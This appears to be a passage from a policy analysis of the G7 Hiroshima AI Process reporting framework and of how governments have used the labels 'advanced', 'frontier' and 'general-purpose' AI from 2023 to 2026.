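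These roles help with cases like the invented start-up (d), which built a legal research product on another company's model. One of the new reporters, Jus Mundi, sells a legal research service. Under version 2.0, such a company can report as an application developer without first deciding whether it has "developed" an advanced AI system or only used one. The roles don't help determine whether a system is "advanced", since a company that trains a very modest model is still a model developer.

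The organisers have good reasons to want many participants. In an OECD (2026) press release, deputy secretary-general Yasushi Masaki said he expected broad participation to contribute to the adoption of AI in "firms of all sizes", which is a different aim from overseeing a few powerful models.

Japan has also built up international support through the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which its prime minister announced in May 2024. Members are meant to support the spirit of the Guiding Principles and the Code. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy, the group had 66 countries and regions by March 2026, including Cambodia, Kenya and Laos. There is also a Partners' Community of 38 companies and other organisations, whose purposes include encouraging AI developers in member countries to report. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced ten new partners in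 October 2025, including the Center. The organisers would have little to offer most countries in the Friends Group if only a dozen companies worldwide could take part.

### Overlap with the EU's rules

In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared the questions in the new questionnaire, version 2.0, with the requirements of the EU's AI Act and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps model providers comply with the Act. *Bridging frameworks*, an article by Ségerie and Salter on the OECD's website, reports that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU regime covers, and that 58% of these align strongly or partly with it.

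The second percentage applies only to the questions in the first, so about 46% of the whole questionnaire aligns with EU requirements. That figure includes both strong and partial matches, so the share of questions a company could answer by copying from its EU paperwork may be much smaller. Ségerie and Salter claim only that companies can base their reports on the evidence they prepare for the EU. This should save work for a company like OpenAI, which has to document its models for the EU anyway.

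The mapping compares the subjects covered, not the kinds of organisation that are meant to respond. Two questionnaires can both cover security testing even if one is for providers of the most capable models and the other is for anyone who wants to fill it in. The overlap therefore doesn't show that "advanced AI systems" now means the same as the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

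### Has "most advanced" lost its meaning?

This openness is arguably a strength. The company that deploys a system, like the bank in BSA's example, may notice harms that its developer cannot see. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Paula Goldman of Salesforce argues that each layer between the model developer and the user adds gaps in accountability, particularly now that agents can make purchases and run code. Salesforce benefits from a scheme that places business software companies beside the leading laboratories, but her argument doesn't depend on that benefit. Small companies can also learn from the published reports, and Bogen and colleagues found that writing one helped organisations clarify responsibilities and spot gaps in their policies.

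The evidence that openness makes companies comparable is weaker. The first reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. A customer choosing between two AI suppliers would learn little by comparing one supplier's account of its model tests with the other's general ethics policy. The tick-boxes and roles in version 2.0 should make comparison easier, though ticked boxes are no easier to verify than written answers.

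Admitting only leading developers wouldn't have solved this problem. Bogen and colleagues observed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which had the resources to give detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail and relied on links to documents they had already published. The vague label may also have kept away some companies whose reports would have been useful. Some specialised companies thought the framework was mainly for foundation model developers and weren't sure it was meant for them.

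The objection that "most advanced" has lost its meaning is still largely right about the reporting framework. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, presents the 31 reports as insights into organisations "developing and deploying the most advanced AI systems". Some of the 31 organisations may deploy such systems by buying access to a leading model, but the OECD has not checked that any of them do. A reader who took the description literally could overestimate how much of the most powerful AI is under public scrutiny, since Meta and xAI have published nothing under the framework.

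The OECD could avoid this confusion and still keep the framework open to everyone by asking each organisation to name the systems it considers "advanced" and say what it is comparing them with. TELUS Digital could then answer "none", as it more or less did in 2025, and still publish a useful report about how it manages AI.

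## Why did governments choose different labels, and which does the G7 use now?

The G7 now uses two labels. The Hiroshima texts on "advanced AI systems" remain in place, but since June 2026 the group's leaders and its French presidency have used "frontier AI models" when writing about finance and security. The G7 gave no reason in its 2023 texts for choosing "advanced AI systems", so any explanation of the motive is an inference from dates, politics and the words themselves.

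### The politics of 2023

By the spring of 2023, the EU and the US were already working on a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing AI. The European Commission's Margrethe Vestager announced the work on 31 May, after a meeting of the two sides' Trade and Technology Council. According to the law firm Covington, they planned to propose the code jointly to the G7 leaders and encourage companies to sign up. Vestager wanted it as a stopgap because the EU's AI Act was not expected to take effect before 2026, and she thought recent progress in generative AI called for action sooner. The council also launched an expert group on the terms needed to assess AI risks, which suggests that officials knew they lacked a common vocabulary.

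The EU had not yet settled its own terms. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the AI Act concentrated on banned and "high-risk" uses of AI. National governments agreed their amendments in late 2022, and in May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament added requirements for providers of foundation models and generative AI. The three institutions then had to negotiate a single text. When the G7 (2023) ministers met on 7 September, "general-purpose AI" and "foundation model" were both still candidates for the EU's main category. A G7 code built on either term might have looked like an attempt to influence the negotiations, which would have been a good reason to choose a different phrase. The ministers still named foundation models as a leading example, however.

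The other two governments with plans of their own, the US and the UK, were starting to use "frontier". The White House had used the word in the commitments it obtained from AI companies in July, and the UK, which had set up a Foundation Model Taskforce, switched to "frontier AI" for its summit. The G7 didn't adopt the word, and its 2023 texts give no reason.

### Did a loose phrase make agreement easier?

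The G7 may have chosen a loose phrase so that governments with very different laws could sign the same text. Reuters' *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* (2023) reported that the G7 leaders accepted in May that approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary". Both October texts let each jurisdiction implement them in its own way, so the EU could pass a binding law while Japan put the principles into voluntary guidelines. The US and the EU chose different numerical thresholds for their own rules, so any threshold in the G7 texts would have contradicted at least one of them.

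But the clause on implementation already gave governments most of the freedom they needed. The texts are not binding, so a government could have accepted a precise definition without changing its own law. The G7 also narrowed the phrase in October, from "advanced" to "the most advanced", which would be odd if it needed a broad term to keep its members in agreement. Two days later, every G7 member endorsed the Bletchley definition, which at least compares a model with the best ones of the day.

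Differences between national laws may well have discouraged the G7 from setting a threshold. But they don't explain why it chose "advanced" over "frontier", which is just as flexible without a threshold. The G7 might simply have preferred an ordinary word.

### "Advanced"

*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "advanced AI" as a default for that reason. The forum is popular with people who work on catastrophic risks, and the post was meant to help them talk to policymakers. It describes the term as neutral and free of jargon, but warns that speakers will usually have to define it. The post records the views of its author and three colleagues, so it is better evidence of how the words sounded to specialists than of why ministers chose them.

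Even those specialists disagreed about what "advanced" meant. One used it for systems significantly more sophisticated than any that existed. Another used "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably for systems ahead of almost all others at the time. A research paper cited in the post, by Ho and colleagues, defined advanced AI as "highly capable and general purpose", which doesn't require a system to be ahead of others. Under the first definition, the G7's Code would not have applied to any system on the market in 2023.

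Judges and officials might understand the term differently again. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that courts in many countries interpret legal terms by their ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean. A judge who read only the title of the G7 Code could reasonably think that any modern chatbot was "advanced".

The same review also gives the best argument for a vague term. A good category is hard to choose while a technology is young and its effects are unclear, and a bad one is hard to change once it is law. A government that uses the term "advanced AI" commits itself to very little, so it can adjust later. A vague term suits a voluntary code better than a law with fines, because companies need to know in advance whether such a law covers them.

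### "Frontier"

"Frontier" more clearly refers to the few models at the leading edge, which were the focus of much AI governance work in 2023. According to the forum post, the word is also well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, who associate it with discovery and with John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier".

The origins of "frontier" make some people suspicious. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI named their new industry body the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and researchers concerned with extreme risks were using the word in their papers at about the same time. The post's author thought that adopting the word might make people seem more sympathetic to industry. Companies flatter their own models by calling them "frontier", but they also make it easier for governments to single them out for stricter rules, as California has done. The term's origins are a reason to check its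 definition carefully, but a government can write its own definition, as the UK did.

The word "frontier" also has a colonial history. One person consulted for the post associated it with American expansion, when settlers claimed land where other people lived as if it were empty. A G7 text is meant to appeal to countries outside the group, including many former colonies, so this association could matter more to diplomats than to engineers. But one person's reaction doesn't show how common the association is, and governments outside the G7 have since endorsed texts that use the word.

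A more practical objection is that talk of the frontier draws attention to future catastrophes and away from harms that people already suffer. The narrow agenda of the UK's summit gives this objection some support, but using the word "frontier" doesn't require such an agenda. In 2026, the G7 leaders wrote about "frontier" models in a paragraph that also covered productivity and labour markets.

Looking only at the most advanced models is also risky, because models that have fallen behind can still be capable enough to do serious damage, and more people can get hold of them. In a 2023 paper on regulating frontier AI, which the forum post discusses, Anderljung and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by defining frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Under that definition, a dangerous model remains a frontier model after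 its competitors overtake it. This makes the category more useful for safety, but it stops matching what most people would understand by "frontier".

### "General-purpose"

According to the forum post, "general-purpose AI" sounded less like science fiction and less closely tied to particular companies than "artificial general intelligence". Mainstream think tanks used the term fairly often. A regulator can also assess whether one model is general-purpose without testing all the others.

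The weakness of "general-purpose AI" is that versatility is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a related complaint about "artificial general intelligence", which a reader quoted under the post. He regretted that the term "emphasizes generality above all else", so that even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could count as general. "General-purpose" also emphasizes generality. Anderljung and colleagues avoided it partly because they meant a narrower class of models and didn't want readers to confuse their category with the EU's.

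Adding a qualifier solves much of this. The forum post suggests "highly capable general-purpose AI", and the UK's definition of frontier AI and the EU's systemic-risk tier both combine breadth with capability. The longer phrase is accurate but clumsy, which may be why politicians prefer a single adjective.

"General-purpose" isn't entirely neutral either. The Institute for Law & AI argues in its review that even definitions that seem neutral draw attention to one feature of a technology and so influence what policymakers do about it. A government that focuses on systems that can do many different tasks will tend to overlook a narrow tool for designing proteins, even if it is dangerous.

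### Rivalry or different jobs?

Governments have not each kept to one label, so the three terms do not correspond to three competing powers. The UK signed both the G7 and the Bletchley texts and treated the two efforts as complementary. There may have been some rivalry over who would host the discussion, as the UK's summit and the G7's announcement came in the same week and both gave their hosts a chance to lead on AI.

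EU leaders also use the UK's term, "frontier". At the G7's June 2026 summit in Evian, France, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked the US to share its best technology and praised the "unprecedented capabilities" of American "frontier models", according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). EU law's term, "general-purpose AI", would not have suited her request, because Europe already has plenty of general-purpose models and she was asking for access to the best ones.

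The choice of labels fits governments' different purposes better than it fits national rivalries. EU legislators needed a category to which they could attach duties and fines. The UK needed a subject for a two-day meeting about severe risks. The G7 was writing voluntary advice for companies, so an approximate category was good enough. This explanation is also an inference, but unlike rivalry, it can explain why the same government uses different terms on different occasions.

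Habit and carelessness probably explain some of the mixture of labels too. The Institute for Law & AI's review collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and found that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. The international network of AI safety institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Yet when the UK and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026, they promised to share information on "frontier AI risks and capabilities" and to keep their national institutes working together, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

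### From "advanced AI" to "frontier AI models"

The G7's usage changed during 2026. In October 2025, its Cyber Expert Group, which brings together cybersecurity specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, was still writing about generative AI, AI agents and "other advanced systems". The group's summary of its statement did not use "frontier" (G7 CEG, 2025).

On 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers adopted a declaration in Paris that doesn't contain the word "frontier" (G7, 2026). They wanted governments to have "an understanding of advanced AI", but they didn't use the full phrase "advanced AI systems", even when they praised the new version of the Hiroshima reporting framework. They mostly wrote about "AI systems and models". The subject alone can't explain this wording, because the same passage covers cyberattacks and the development of chemical and biological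 weapons, which governments usually discuss as risks of frontier AI.

Less than three weeks later, the leaders used the other label, referring twice to "frontier artificial intelligence models" in the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), dated 17 June. Citing the rapid progress of these models, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI. They also asked the Cyber Expert Group, which had written about "advanced systems" eight months earlier, to share more information in light of recent developments in frontier models. The leaders did not define the term. Three non-members, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, also supported the statement.

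Two events shortly before the summit had drawn the leaders' attention to the most capable models. According to an analysis by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the release of the Mythos model had shocked them by exposing weaknesses in the cybersecurity of their governments, armed forces and companies. Then President Trump signed an order cutting off other countries, including G7 members, from the newest American models. Both events concerned only a few top systems, for which "frontier" is the more exact word. The companies also used that word themselves, so the leaders may have picked it up without meaning to replace the Hiroshima term.

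The digital ministers met again online on 20 October, and this time France, as chair, issued a statement specifically on the security of frontier AI models. 春夏冬 (2026) described the statement in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, using the Japanese government's provisional translation. The ministers discussed what providers could do to reduce risks at every stage of development, including before release. They also considered setting up a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work when a serious problem arose, but did not decide to.

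France used "frontier AI models" in the statement as shorthand for "frontier AI models and systems". This blurs the distinction between a model and the product built around it, as the Hiroshima texts also do.

France also presented the work under the new label as building on the Hiroshima AI Process and the May declaration, and listed the Hiroshima reporting framework among the existing tools that could help. The framework is an imperfect fit, because most of the organisations that report under it don't develop frontier models.

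A chair's statement also carries less weight than a text that all the members have adopted, because it is the chair's own account of the meeting and the other governments need not agree to each sentence. At Evian, by contrast, the leaders had adopted nine statements unanimously, according to President Macron's remarks to reporters, published by the G7 Research Group. In October, France attributed one judgement to its presidency alone. It said that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, which makes their opportunities and risks "inherently global", in the English wording France used three weeks later.

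That wording comes from the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration of 9 November that is not a G7 text. The near-identical sentence suggests that French officials reused wording from one document in the other. The signatories begin with a shared interest in "advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe, useful and widely available. They use "frontier models" when discussing risks and commitments, and promise a common framework for evaluating these models and managing their risks. They list the Hiroshima process among the earlier efforts the declaration builds on, along with the Frontier Safety Commitments that companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul.

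The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the companies Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI and the countries Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway among the signatories. Canada and France were the only G7 countries to sign on the day, so the Call is better evidence of French usage than of any agreement within the G7.
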